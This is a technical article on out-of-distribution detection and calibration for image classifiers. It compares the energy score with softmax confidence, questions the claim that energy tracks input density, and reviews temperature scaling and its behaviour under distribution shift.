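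Rearranging the equation gives $-E(x) = z_{\max} - \log \max_k p_k$. Softmax confidence lies between $1/K$ and 1, so the second term adds at least 0 and at most $\log K$:

$$z_{\max} \leq -E(x) \leq z_{\max} + \log K.$$

Negative energy exceeds the largest logit by at most 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000, and it reaches this limit only if all the logits are equal. The gap shrinks as confidence rises, from 0.69 at 50% confidence to 0.01 at 99%, so the two scores are nearly equal for confident predictions.

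The rearranged equation also implies that, of two inputs with the same largest logit, the one with lower softmax confidence has the higher negative energy. The logits (10, 0, 0) give a negative energy of 10.0001 and a confidence of 99.99%, while (10, 10, 0) give 10.69 and 50%. This is reasonable for judging whether an input belongs to any known class, since the second input strongly resembles two of them. But it is a drawback for catching mistakes, because the classifier's answer on the second input is close to a random choice between those two classes. This fits the ImageNet comparison by Yang and colleagues, in which energy matched softmax confidence at detecting new classes but was worse at detecting failures.

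The largest logit can also be used alone as a score. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, proposed it for detecting new classes because softmax removes much of the information about the size of a network's features, and unfamiliar images tend to have smaller features. They trained a small network on some of the classes in each of several image collections and used other classes as unfamiliar data. Most of the improvement came from better training, such as more varied images and more passes through the data, which raised the mean AUROC of softmax confidence over six tests from a previously published 79.0% to 92.8%. Switching to the largest logit raised the mean further to 94.6%, with a gain of 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 but only 0.3 on Tiny ImageNet.

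The best score depends on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared softmax confidence, the largest logit and energy on several image classifiers. Softmax confidence was best for ResNet-50d, energy for MobileNetV3, and the largest logit for a Swin Transformer. All three scores use the same logits, so trying all three takes little extra work.

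### The original results

Liu and colleagues illustrate the energy score with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and two images, one from CIFAR-10 and one of a house number from SVHN. Their softmax confidences are 1.0 and 0.99, and their negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11.

Softmax confidence also ranks the two images correctly, since 1.0 is more than 0.99, but it may still fail to reject the house number. If more than 5% of familiar images have a confidence below 0.99, a threshold that accepts 95% of them will also accept the house number. Energy helps only if the corresponding threshold is above 7.11, which can't be determined from a single pair of images.

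The evidence comes from the larger tests of a WideResNet, a common type of image network, on six collections of unfamiliar images. Each cell in the table gives the softmax confidence result first, then the energy result. LSUN, iSUN and Places365 are collections of scenes.

| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10 network, FPR95 | CIFAR-10 network, AUROC | CIFAR-100 network, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN (cropped) | 30.8% → 8.3% | 95.7% → 98.4% | 66.5% → 35.3% |
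| LSUN (resized) | 52.2% → 27.6% | 91.4% → 94.2% | 82.4% → 79.5% |
| iSUN | 56.0% → 33.7% | 89.8% → 92.6% | 82.8% → 81.0% |
| Places365 | 59.5% → 40.1% | 88.2% → 89.9% | 82.8% → 80.6% |
| Textures | 59.3% → 52.8% | 88.5% → 85.2% | 83.3% → 79.4% |
| SVHN | 48.5% → 35.6% | 91.9% → 91.0% | 84.6% → 85.8% |
| Mean | 51.04% → 33.01% | 90.90% → 91.88% | 80.41% → 73.60% |

For the CIFAR-10 network, FPR95 fell on all six collections, by 18 points on average. AUROC rose by only one point on average and fell on Textures and SVHN. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, energy rejected more textures than softmax confidence did. At stricter thresholds it must have rejected fewer, because AUROC fell. Some textures therefore had higher negative energies than many familiar images. Someone willing to reject more than 5% of familiar inputs might do better with softmax confidence.

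For the CIFAR-100 network, about three quarters of the mean improvement came from the cropped LSUN scenes. On the other five collections, mean FPR95 fell only from 83.2% to 81.3%, which would make little difference in practice. For a third network, which Liu and colleagues trained on house numbers, mean FPR95 fell more, from 22.5% to 13.8%.

Later results on ImageNet also depend on the unfamiliar data. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (Burapacheep and Li, 2024) reports results for a ResNet-50. On three collections of "far" OOD images, energy reduced mean FPR95 from 51.5% to 38.4%. On NINCO, a "near" OOD collection built to avoid overlap with ImageNet's classes, energy raised FPR95 from 56.9% to 60.6%, and AUROC stayed close to 80%.

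### The claim that energy measures density

Liu and colleagues describe energy as "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". The density $p(x)$ is high where inputs are common in the training distribution and low where they are rare. If a classifier's energy tracked this density, a low score would mean that the input was rare in the training distribution, which would give a detector a much stronger basis than a rule of thumb.

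The claim rests on a standard way of turning energies into probabilities:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-E(x)}\,dx.$$

The number $Z$ makes the total probability 1 and is the same for every input. Taking logarithms gives $\log p(x) = -E(x) - \log Z$, so ranking inputs by negative energy gives the same order as ranking them by this density.

The mathematics is correct, but it works for almost any score. For example, setting $-E(x)$ to an image's average brightness gives a density that is higher for brighter images. Only training can make a density defined this way resemble the distribution of the data.

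Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, had already used the same formula, but they trained their network for it. They observed that adding the same constant to every logit changes the density but not the class probabilities, so the offset can describe how common an input is. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) is therefore trained with the usual cross-entropy loss and a second objective that raises negative energy on training images and lowers it on images the model generates. To generate an image, the model starts from random noise or an earlier generated image and takes 20 small steps towards higher negative energy, adding some noise at each step.

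Training for this second goal takes a lot of computation and is unstable. It regularly diverged, and the researchers had to restart it with different settings. The finished model classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard WideResNet.

An ordinary classifier has only the first goal. Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilized Training of Joint Energy-Based Models and Their Practical Applications*, point out that shift invariance allows a different shift $c(x)$ for every input, so standard training does not optimise $p(x)$ at all. An extreme choice of $c(x)$ shows how little the loss constrains energy. Suppose one subtracts twice the log-sum-exp from every logit of a trained classifier. Every probability, prediction and loss value stays the same, but the new log-sum-exp is

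$$\log \sum_k e^{z_k} - 2 \log \sum_k e^{z_k} = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k},$$

which reverses the ranking. A detector with an AUROC of 92% would now have one of 8%. A real network might be unable to represent this function exactly, but the cross-entropy loss would give it no reason to prefer the original logits.

Liu and colleagues also argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, because it raises the logit of the correct class. This is mostly true, as a small calculation shows. If one training step could change the logits directly, it would change each one in proportion to $y_k - p_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. To first order, negative energy would then change in proportion to

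$$\sum_k p_k (y_k - p_k) = p_y - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

This is never negative if the classifier already predicts the correct class $y$, but it can be negative if the prediction is wrong. For example, if the correct class has a probability of 10% and the only other class has 90%, the result is 0.10 − 0.82 = −0.72. Training thus raises negative energy on the examples that the classifier gets right, which are most of them by the end. The changes to the logits add up to zero, so this increase comes entirely from the gaps between the logits. It reflects a more decisive classification and carries no separate information about how common the input is.

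The experiments are also evidence against density as the explanation. The table shows AUROCs for detectors that treat CIFAR-10 as familiar. The last row comes from Liu and colleagues and the others from Grathwohl and colleagues. Glow is a generative model that computes an exact density for each image.

| Score | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-100 | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density from Glow | 5% | 55% | 57% |
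| Density from JEM | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| Softmax confidence from JEM | 89% | 87% | 79% |
| Softmax confidence from an ordinary WideResNet | 93% | 85% | 62% |
| Energy from an ordinary WideResNet | 91% | 87% | 78% |

Approximating density does not seem to explain why energy works, because models trained to learn the density did worse on house numbers. JEM's density scored 67% and Glow's scored 5%, while the energy of a network with no such training scored 91%. JEM's unstable training may have produced a poor estimate of the density, but Glow's density is exact for the model it has learned. Glow's score means that house numbers almost always had a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. JEM's softmax confidence also scored higher than its density on all three collections.

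Density can fail as a score even if the estimate is good. Grathwohl and colleagues note that a point can have a high density and still be very unlikely to appear in a sample. For example, if 3,072 independent numbers, as many as there are in a CIFAR-10 image, are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest where all the numbers are 0. Nearly all samples are about 55 units away from that point, because there is much more space at that distance than close to it. A density threshold would accept an input of all zeros, even though it would be plainly abnormal. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore tried a score based on how steeply the log-density changes around an input, and JEM's AUROC on house numbers rose from 67% to 83%.

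Yixuan Li, who co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced the energy score, has since qualified its density claim. In a 2024 paper, Burapacheep and Li give a proof that energy computed from ordinary logits does not necessarily reflect log-likelihood. They instead use a network whose final-layer features and class weight vectors all have length 1. If the features of each class cluster around its weight vector in a particular bell-like shape on the sphere, and all classes are equally common, the log-sum-exp equals the log-density of the features plus a constant, up to a fixed scaling factor. On the "far" collections for ImageNet, this method reduced mean FPR95 from 38.4% with ordinary energy to 15.3%.

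This result requires training a different network. The density is also that of the features rather than the images, and it is correct only if the features follow the assumed distribution, because the training loss concerns only the probability of each class given the features.

Training on examples of unfamiliar data can give energy a different meaning. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that when this training uses the method of Liu and colleagues, the ideal energy tracks the probability that an input came from the familiar data rather than the unfamiliar data, which is different from the input's density.

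### What energy measures if the logits average zero

Energy often beats softmax confidence, so something other than density must explain its success. An exact identity helps to narrow this down. Let $\bar z$ be the mean of an input's logits. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data*, start from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Let $U$ be the uniform distribution, which gives each class a probability of $1/K$. Its divergence from the softmax output $p$ is

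$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p) = \sum_k \frac{1}{K} \log \frac{1/K}{p_k} = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k .$$

Substituting $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ and rearranging gives

$$-E(x) = \bar z + \log K + \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p).$$

The term $\log K$ is constant, and the KL divergence depends only on the softmax probabilities, so any information that energy adds to those probabilities comes from the mean logit $\bar z$. If the mean logit were zero for every input, the full list of probabilities would determine the energy.

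The mean is likely to be close to zero in many networks. The argument below is derived from known results about training and depends on assumptions about the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

Because the last layer computes $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, the gradient for each weight vector $w_k$ is the gradient for the logit $z_k$ multiplied by the features $h$. The logit gradients add up to zero over the classes, so the weight gradients do too. Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of each gradient from the corresponding weights, so the sum of the class weight vectors never changes. The same is true of the sum of the constants $b_k$. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, also shrinks their sum. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive the result for a learning rate $\eta$ and weight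 decay $\lambda$. After $n$ steps,

$$\sum_k w_k(n) \approx e^{-\lambda \eta n} \sum_k w_k(0).$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and 40,000 steps, a weight decay of 0.0001 leaves 67% of the original sum, 0.0005 leaves 14%, and 0.005 leaves about two billionths. The training data do not appear in the formula. Kunin and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on Tiny ImageNet and found that the sums followed the predicted curves almost perfectly. Momentum, which makes each step depend on an average of past gradients, does not stop the sum from shrinking, because those gradients also add up to zero. With very strong momentum, the sum oscillates as it shrinks.

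The sum is usually small from the start. If the initial weight vectors are drawn independently from a distribution with mean zero, their average is about $1/\sqrt{K}$ as long as a typical one, or about 3% as long for 1,000 classes. The mean logit is the dot product of this average vector and the features, plus the mean of the constants, so it should be small too.

Many training recipes exempt the constants $b_k$ from weight decay, which leaves their mean at its initial value. The argument still holds, because this mean adds the same amount to the negative energy of every input, shifting the threshold by that amount without changing the ranking.

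The assumption about the optimiser matters more. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each gradient by a running measure of its usual size. Suppose the gradients for one weight in each of three classes are −0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and these are also their usual sizes. They add up to zero, but after the division they become −1, 1 and 1, which add up to 1. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes how these nonzero sums can accumulate and move the mean logit during language model training. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) measured this effect and found that the mean logit diverged at high learning rates unless training included some correction for it.

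Some training losses, such as z-loss, also act directly on the offset. Z-loss penalizes the size of the log-sum-exp. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) explains that shifting all the logits changes z-loss but not cross-entropy. The language models with z-loss in the centering study had negative mean logits, as the identity above predicts, because holding the log-sum-exp near zero forces $\bar z$ towards $-\log K - \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p)$. In such a network the mean logit varies with the input, and energy may behave quite differently than in an ordinary image classifier.

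The available measurements on image classifiers mostly support the zero-mean picture. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, examined 84 trained ImageNet classifiers and found that most had mean logits very close to zero. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) cites their finding that subtracting the mean from the logits made no difference for the vast majority of the models. Cattelan and Silva studied how to detect mistakes, so their results do not settle how the mean behaves on unfamiliar inputs in the few exceptional networks.

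Anyone with access to a network's weights can check without any data whether the mean logit varies between inputs. They can average the class weight vectors in the last layer and compare the length of the result with that of a typical class vector. If the average is negligible by comparison, the mean logit is practically the same for all inputs. With test data, one can also compute the energy score twice, once from the original logits and once after subtracting each input's mean logit. Any difference in AUROC is due to the mean logit.

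### Why energy can still help

If the offset is constant, energy and softmax confidence summarize the same probabilities differently. Softmax confidence depends mainly on the classes with the next-highest probabilities after the predicted class, while energy also reflects how small the probabilities of all the other classes are.

In a hypothetical four-class network, the logits always add up to zero. A familiar photograph shows objects from two of the classes and gets the logits (6, 6, −6, −6). An unfamiliar image weakly resembles one class and gets (4, −1.33, −1.33, −1.33).

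| Input | Softmax confidence | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, showing two classes | 50.0% | 6.69 |
| Unfamiliar, weakly resembling one class | 98.6% | 4.01 |

Softmax confidence ranks the unfamiliar image as much more familiar than the familiar photograph, and energy reverses the order. A constant offset in the logits can't explain the reversal, because both sets of logits have a mean of zero. The familiar photograph scores well on energy because it strongly matches two classes and clearly doesn't match the other two.

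This could explain why energy often improves FPR95 more than AUROC. Ambiguous familiar images have low softmax confidence, which lowers the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. If energy gives these images higher scores, the threshold can rise and exclude more unfamiliar images. This also fits Yang and colleagues' earlier finding that the largest raw logit ranked misclassified familiar photographs higher.

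This advantage depends on the pattern of logits among the losing classes. If those logits were all equal and the mean logit were zero, an input with a higher largest logit would always have both a higher confidence and a higher negative energy. The two scores would then rank every input identically, apart from rounding, and have the same AUROC and FPR95. The weakness of softmax confidence therefore cannot be explained by its being near 100% for most familiar images alone, since squeezing scores together does not change their order.

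Tian and colleagues offer a geometric description of what remains. The KL divergence is at most $z_{\max} - \bar z$ and at least that amount minus $\log K$. If the constants $b_k$ are zero, then

$$z_{\max} - \bar z = \lVert h \rVert \left( \max_k \lVert w_k \rVert \cos\phi_k - \frac{1}{K} \sum_k \lVert w_k \rVert \cos\phi_k \right),$$

where $\phi_k$ is the angle between the features and the weight vector of class $k$. The first factor is the length of the feature vector, and the factor in brackets measures how much better the features match the best class than the average class. Tian and colleagues associate a short feature vector with covariate shift, such as noise or blur, and a poor match in direction with new classes. Softmax confidence also depends on length and direction, but it compares the best class mainly with its nearest rivals instead of the average class. For a photograph of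 a dog that could be either of two similar breeds, the lead over the nearest rival is small while the lead over the average of 1,000 classes is large.

Li and colleagues found that switching to the largest logit improved results on textures. The switch restores the offset, but it also changes how the score treats ambiguous images, so the improvement alone cannot show that the offset was responsible.

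A mean of zero also provides a way around the need for logits. Setting $\bar z = 0$ in the identity gives

$$-E(x) = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_k \log p_k,$$

so anyone with the complete list of probabilities could compute the score after all. The average gives a class with a probability of one in a billion the same weight as the predicted class. The method therefore needs every probability at high precision, and a list of the top five classes or percentages rounded to two decimal places won't do.

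The same condition implies that energy does not fix overconfidence far from the training data. In the theorem of Hein and colleagues on ReLU networks, the gap between the largest logit and every other logit grows without limit as an input moves outwards in almost any direction. If the logits average zero, the largest logit equals the mean of its gaps to all the logits, including the gap of zero to itself:

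$$z_{\max} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_j (z_{\max} - z_j).$$

Negative energy is never smaller than the largest logit, so if that logit grows without limit as inputs move away from the training data, negative energy does too. Far enough out, an input will have a higher score than any familiar one. The density interpretation also fails in this case, because $e^{-E(x)}$ grows in almost every direction and its integral over all possible inputs is infinite, so no finite $Z$ can turn it into a probability distribution. Images avoid the infinite integral because their pixel values are limited, but this argument does not rule out very high negative energy for unusual images within those limits.

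## Fitting a temperature so that probabilities match accuracy

An energy score ranks inputs by familiarity, but it does not tell a user how likely an answer is to be right. Someone weighing the cost of a mistake against the cost of a manual check needs that probability, and softmax confidence often overstates it. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before softmax:

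$$p_k(T) = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

For the dog photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 84.4% to 62.9%. Every class approaches a probability of $1/K$ as $T$ grows, while the top class approaches 100% as $T$ approaches zero. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the logits, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

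### Fitting and checking

The standard procedure comes from the 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues:

1. Hold out labelled familiar inputs. The validation set used to choose training settings will do.
2. Run the network on them once and store the logits and labels.
3. Keep the weights fixed and find the single number $T$ that minimises the mean cross-entropy on these inputs.
4. Use this $T$ for all new inputs, after checking calibration on further labelled data that played no part in the fit.

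The search for $T$ takes a fraction of a second. Unlike the energy score, temperature scaling can be done with the probabilities alone, because dividing their logarithms by $T$ and applying softmax gives the same result as starting from the logits.

For the check in step 4, most papers report the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo and colleagues sort the predictions into 15 bins by confidence, take the difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences in proportion to the number of predictions:

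$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{15} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The table shows some of their results. Matrix scaling is a more flexible method that replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, where the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ are fitted on the same held-out data.

| Data and network | ECE before | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.6% | 0.83% | 1.0% |
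| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 25.49% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% | did not converge |
| News articles in 20 categories | 8.02% | 4.11% | 9.1% |
| Reuters news articles | 0.85% | 0.91% | 1.58% |

With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters to fit, while temperature scaling has one. Guo and colleagues had 5,000 images for the fitting. They also tried giving each class its own multiplier, and the fitted multipliers were nearly equal, so most of the miscalibration on these test sets came from the overall scale of the logits.

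ECE needs a fairly large test set. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes ten predictions with 80% confidence, its accuracy on them will differ from 80% by about ten percentage points on average, just by chance. ECE also gives a perfect score to a classifier that states its overall accuracy as its confidence on every input. For these reasons, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) relies mainly on cross-entropy and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the true labels. Both penalise uninformative probabilities as well as miscalibrated ones.

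### Properties of the fit

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, work out when the fit has a sensible answer. It is easiest to write the loss in terms of $\beta = 1/T$. For $n$ held-out inputs with logits $z_{ik}$ and correct classes $y_i$,

$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\log \sum_k e^{\beta z_{ik}} - \beta z_{i y_i}\Bigr).$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to $1/T$ is the average, over the inputs, of the probability-weighted mean logit minus the logit of the correct class. At the minimum, these two logits are equal on average. The second derivative is the average variance of the logits, weighted by the same probabilities. Because a variance cannot be negative, the loss is convex in $1/T$, and any standard one-dimensional search will find its minimum.

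If the classifier gets at least one held-out input wrong, the minimum is unique. The best $\beta$ is finite because raising $\beta$ without limit would push the probability of that input's correct class towards zero and its loss towards infinity. If the classifier makes no errors, the loss keeps falling as $\beta$ grows, so $T$ goes to zero and the confidence of every prediction approaches 100%.

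This can easily happen by chance, since a classifier that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 held-out inputs. Mattei and Loureiro mention two remedies. One is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that scaling can never make the classifier more confident. The other is to smooth the labels slightly, for example by counting 50 correct answers out of 50 as 51 out of 52. Smoothing is better for an underconfident network, which needs a temperature below 1.

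The opposite extreme, an infinite temperature, is rarer. *SupportCal* (2026) gives a condition for a finite best temperature in a weighted version of this loss. For the ordinary version, the condition is that the correct class's logit is higher, on average, than the mean of the input's logits. Otherwise the best $\beta$ is zero, the temperature is infinite, and every class gets the same probability. If the fitted temperature keeps growing towards infinity, a mismatch between the order of the labels and the order of the logits is a more likely cause than extreme overconfidence in the network.

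### The only linear rescaling that keeps every prediction

Matrix scaling can change the predicted class. If it halves the dog logit and leaves the cat logit alone, logits of 4 for dog and 3 for cat become 2 and 3, and the answer changes from dog to cat. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear method that never does this. If $Wz + b$ has its largest entry in the same place as $z$ for every possible $z$, then

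$$Wz + b = \beta z + (\alpha \cdot z + \gamma)\,\mathbf{1},$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number, $\alpha$ is a vector, $\gamma$ is a number and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The bracket adds the same amount to every logit. Softmax ignores it because of shift invariance, which leaves $\beta z$, or temperature scaling with $T = 1/\beta$.

The theorem covers all possible logits, so a particular matrix might still preserve every prediction on a given data set. But a method that guarantees unchanged predictions and is more flexible than a single temperature must be nonlinear, as when the temperature varies with the input.

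### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has two classes, and on every familiar input the logit of the predicted class exceeds the other by 4. Its confidence is always $1/(1 + e^{-4})$, or 98.2%, but it is right only 90% of the time. The best temperature makes the confidence equal the accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-4/T}} = 0.9 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{4}{T} = \ln 9 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T = \frac{4}{\ln 9} \approx 1.82$$

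Cross-entropy falls from 0.418 to 0.325, and the ECE falls from 8.2% to zero. On familiar inputs the calibration is now perfect.

An unfamiliar input with a logit gap of 8 would have had a confidence of 99.97% before scaling. After scaling, its confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-8/1.82})$, or 98.8%. If the input belongs to neither class, any answer is wrong, but the calibrated classifier still gives it a higher confidence than it gives any familiar input.

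The held-out data contained no gaps of 8, so the fitted temperature does not reflect how often such predictions are right. If they were right 60% of the time, the best temperature for them would be $8/\ln 1.5$, or 19.7. No single temperature would then suit both groups, because using 19.7 for everything would reduce the confidence on familiar inputs to 55%, although 90% of those answers are correct.

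A shift can also make the fitted temperature wrong without introducing new classes. If blur left every gap at 4 but cut accuracy to 60%, the right temperature would be 9.9. If a change of camera doubled every gap and left accuracy at 90%, it would be 3.64. Guo and colleagues state that their method assumes the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution.

Weighting the held-out inputs to resemble the new data can relax this assumption under some conditions. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* explains that the relation between inputs and labels must stay the same, and that the held-out data must include every kind of input found in the new data. Inputs unlike anything in the held-out set violate the second condition, and inputs from new classes violate both.

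### Calibration under distribution shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large test of this problem in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They fitted temperatures on clean images, then measured calibration on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, replacing a growing share of its input categories with random ones. For comparison, they used an ensemble, which averaged the probabilities of ten separately trained networks. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE over all the corrupted versions of each data set.

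| Data | Uncalibrated: median, upper quartile | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.7%, 28.8% | 4.9%, 18.0% | 3.7%, 11.0% |
| ImageNet | 10.2%, 16.4% | 7.2%, 12.9% | 3.2%, 5.3% |
| Advertisement clicks | 9.7%, 13.5% | 11.3%, 14.9% | 10.0%, 14.1% |

Temperature scaling helped on shifted images in this paper, although people often cite it as evidence that the method fails under shift. A temperature fitted on clean images still reduced calibration error on corrupted ones, because the networks were overconfident on both. The reduction was not large enough, and the remaining error grew with the severity of the corruption. On the click data, temperature scaling made calibration worse.

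Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image networks with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) and found that the newer ones were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Fitting the temperatures on a tenth of the ImageNet validation images reduced ECE from 9.4% to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and from 3.8% to 2.1% for an older vision transformer.

The correction could worsen calibration under shift. Corruption lowers accuracy faster than confidence, so an underconfident network at first becomes better calibrated as its images get worse. A temperature below 1 removes the underconfidence that offsets the drop in accuracy. For EVA, temperature scaling raised ECE by 1.8 percentage points at the fourth of five corruption levels and by 3.4 points at the fifth. ConvNeXt still benefited on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, but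 not on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them. The older ResNet and vision transformer improved on both. Whether a temperature fitted on familiar data helps elsewhere therefore depends partly on whether it is above or below 1.

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern for chest X-rays in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* They trained two networks on the CheXpert collection to recognise a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs, fitted a temperature for each network and condition, and tested the results on another collection, MIMIC-CXR. All four temperatures were between 0.75 and 0.82. On MIMIC-CXR, ECE hardly changed (−0.3 to +0.6 percentage points), but mean confidence on wrong answers rose in all four cases, for example from 72.1% to 76.4%.

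A temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong, so the rise on wrong answers is not a separate finding about shift. The lack of improvement in ECE is more informative. The fit also used only 202 images, the same ones used to select the networks, so a poor estimate of the temperature may explain part of the failure.

A network can be so well calibrated on clean data that temperature scaling has nothing to correct there. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 pre-trained image networks on satellite and aerial pictures. They trained only a new last layer for each task and held out 400 clean images to fit the calibration. On two of the collections, networks pre-trained on satellite or aerial images had a mean ECE of 2.3% on clean pictures and 44% under heavy simulated cloud. For general-purpose networks, the figures were 2.4%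 and 25%. When a network is this well calibrated on clean pictures, the fitted temperature will be close to 1 and will barely change the output on cloudy ones. Lehmann and colleagues found that temperature scaling could not correct the miscalibration caused by cloud. A more elaborate last layer, based on a Gaussian process, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures.

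### Letting the temperature depend on the energy

A temperature that varies with the input could in principle be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. Kim and Kwon, in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, a 2024 conference paper, use the energy score to set it. Their method needs labelled familiar inputs and a smaller set of images from outside the known classes. For CIFAR-10 they used 5,000 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones, and for ImageNet 12,500 and 3,500. The fit has four stages:

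1. Fit an ordinary temperature $T_0$ on the familiar inputs.
2. Compute the energy of every input in both sets.
3. Fit one bell curve, $P_1$, to the energies of the correctly classified inputs, and another, $P_2$, to those of the misclassified and unfamiliar inputs together.
4. Choose two numbers, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, that minimise the mean squared error of the probabilities when each input has the temperature

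$$T(x) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_1(E(x)) + \theta_2 P_2(E(x)).$$

Suppose $T_0$ is 1.8 and both curves have a standard deviation of 2, with the curve for correct predictions centred on a negative energy of 12 and the curve for the rest centred on 7. With $\theta_1 = 2$ and $\theta_2 = 10$, an input with a negative energy of 12 gets a temperature of 1.49, and one with a negative energy of 7 gets 3.78. The predicted class stays the same as long as the temperature is positive.

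The method lets the shared offset of the logits affect the probabilities. Kirscher and colleagues prove that scaling the logits by a predicted temperature preserves softmax's shift invariance only if the predicted temperature stays the same when all the logits shift equally, and energy changes under such shifts. However, networks whose logits average close to zero have little offset to recover.

Kim and Kwon tested the method on clean images and on images with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels. The table shows mean ECE over these five levels and the clean images, which count as a sixth level.

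| Data and network | Uncalibrated | Single temperature | Energy-based temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-201 | 12.90% | 9.30% | 4.47% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 32.49% | 12.54% | 7.35% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-201 | 6.99% | 5.49% | 4.92% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 7.32% | 5.57% | 5.31% |

The gains over a single temperature were large on the CIFAR collections and small on ImageNet. The scaled confidence was hardly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and textures as the unfamiliar data, its AUROC was 75.0%, compared with 74.8% for a single temperature and 74.2% with no scaling.

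The formula also fails to correct overconfidence far from the data. In the illustration, an input with a negative energy of 30 lies far outside both bell curves, so both corrections vanish and its temperature returns to 1.8. The theorem of Hein and colleagues predicts that ReLU networks produce enormous logits far from the training data. Inputs with such logits would get the ordinary temperature, and the network's predictions on them would remain overconfident.

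Energy is one of several signals that can set the temperature. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) uses the gap between the top logits and reports lower calibration error than a single temperature on corrupted photographs and on sketches. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the rank of an input's confidence instead. However, *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) points out that methods that learn a separate temperature for each node in a network of linked data points, using only familiar data, fail under shift as a single temperature does.

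Kim and Kwon's gains may have come from the unfamiliar images in their calibration data, which the methods they compared against did not have. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, using eight tasks with real shifts, such as new hospitals, scanners and locations, and six network designs per task. They gave ordinary temperature scaling the same unfamiliar images, pictures of textures unrelated to the tasks, with a target probability of $1/K$ for each class. A single temperature then did at least as well as the energy-based method. Once they accounted for the unfamiliar images, they found no significant difference between the calibration methods.

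Roschewitz and colleagues recommend fitting the temperature on about one unfamiliar image for every ten familiar ones. In the two-class example, adding unfamiliar inputs with a gap of 8 in that proportion raises the fitted temperature from 1.82 to 2.75. Confidence on the unfamiliar inputs falls from 98.8% to 94.8%, still far too high, and confidence on the familiar ones falls from 90% to 81%, which is now too low. Roschewitz and colleagues saw this trade-off on several of their tasks, with calibration improving on shifted data and getting worse on familiar data.

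For ensembles, adding unfamiliar images when fitting the temperature often made calibration worse on both familiar and shifted inputs. Fitting an ordinary temperature for each network on familiar data and then averaging the scaled probabilities worked best under shift. Fitting one temperature after averaging gave better calibration on familiar data in most of the tasks, so the better order depends on whether familiar or shifted inputs matter more.

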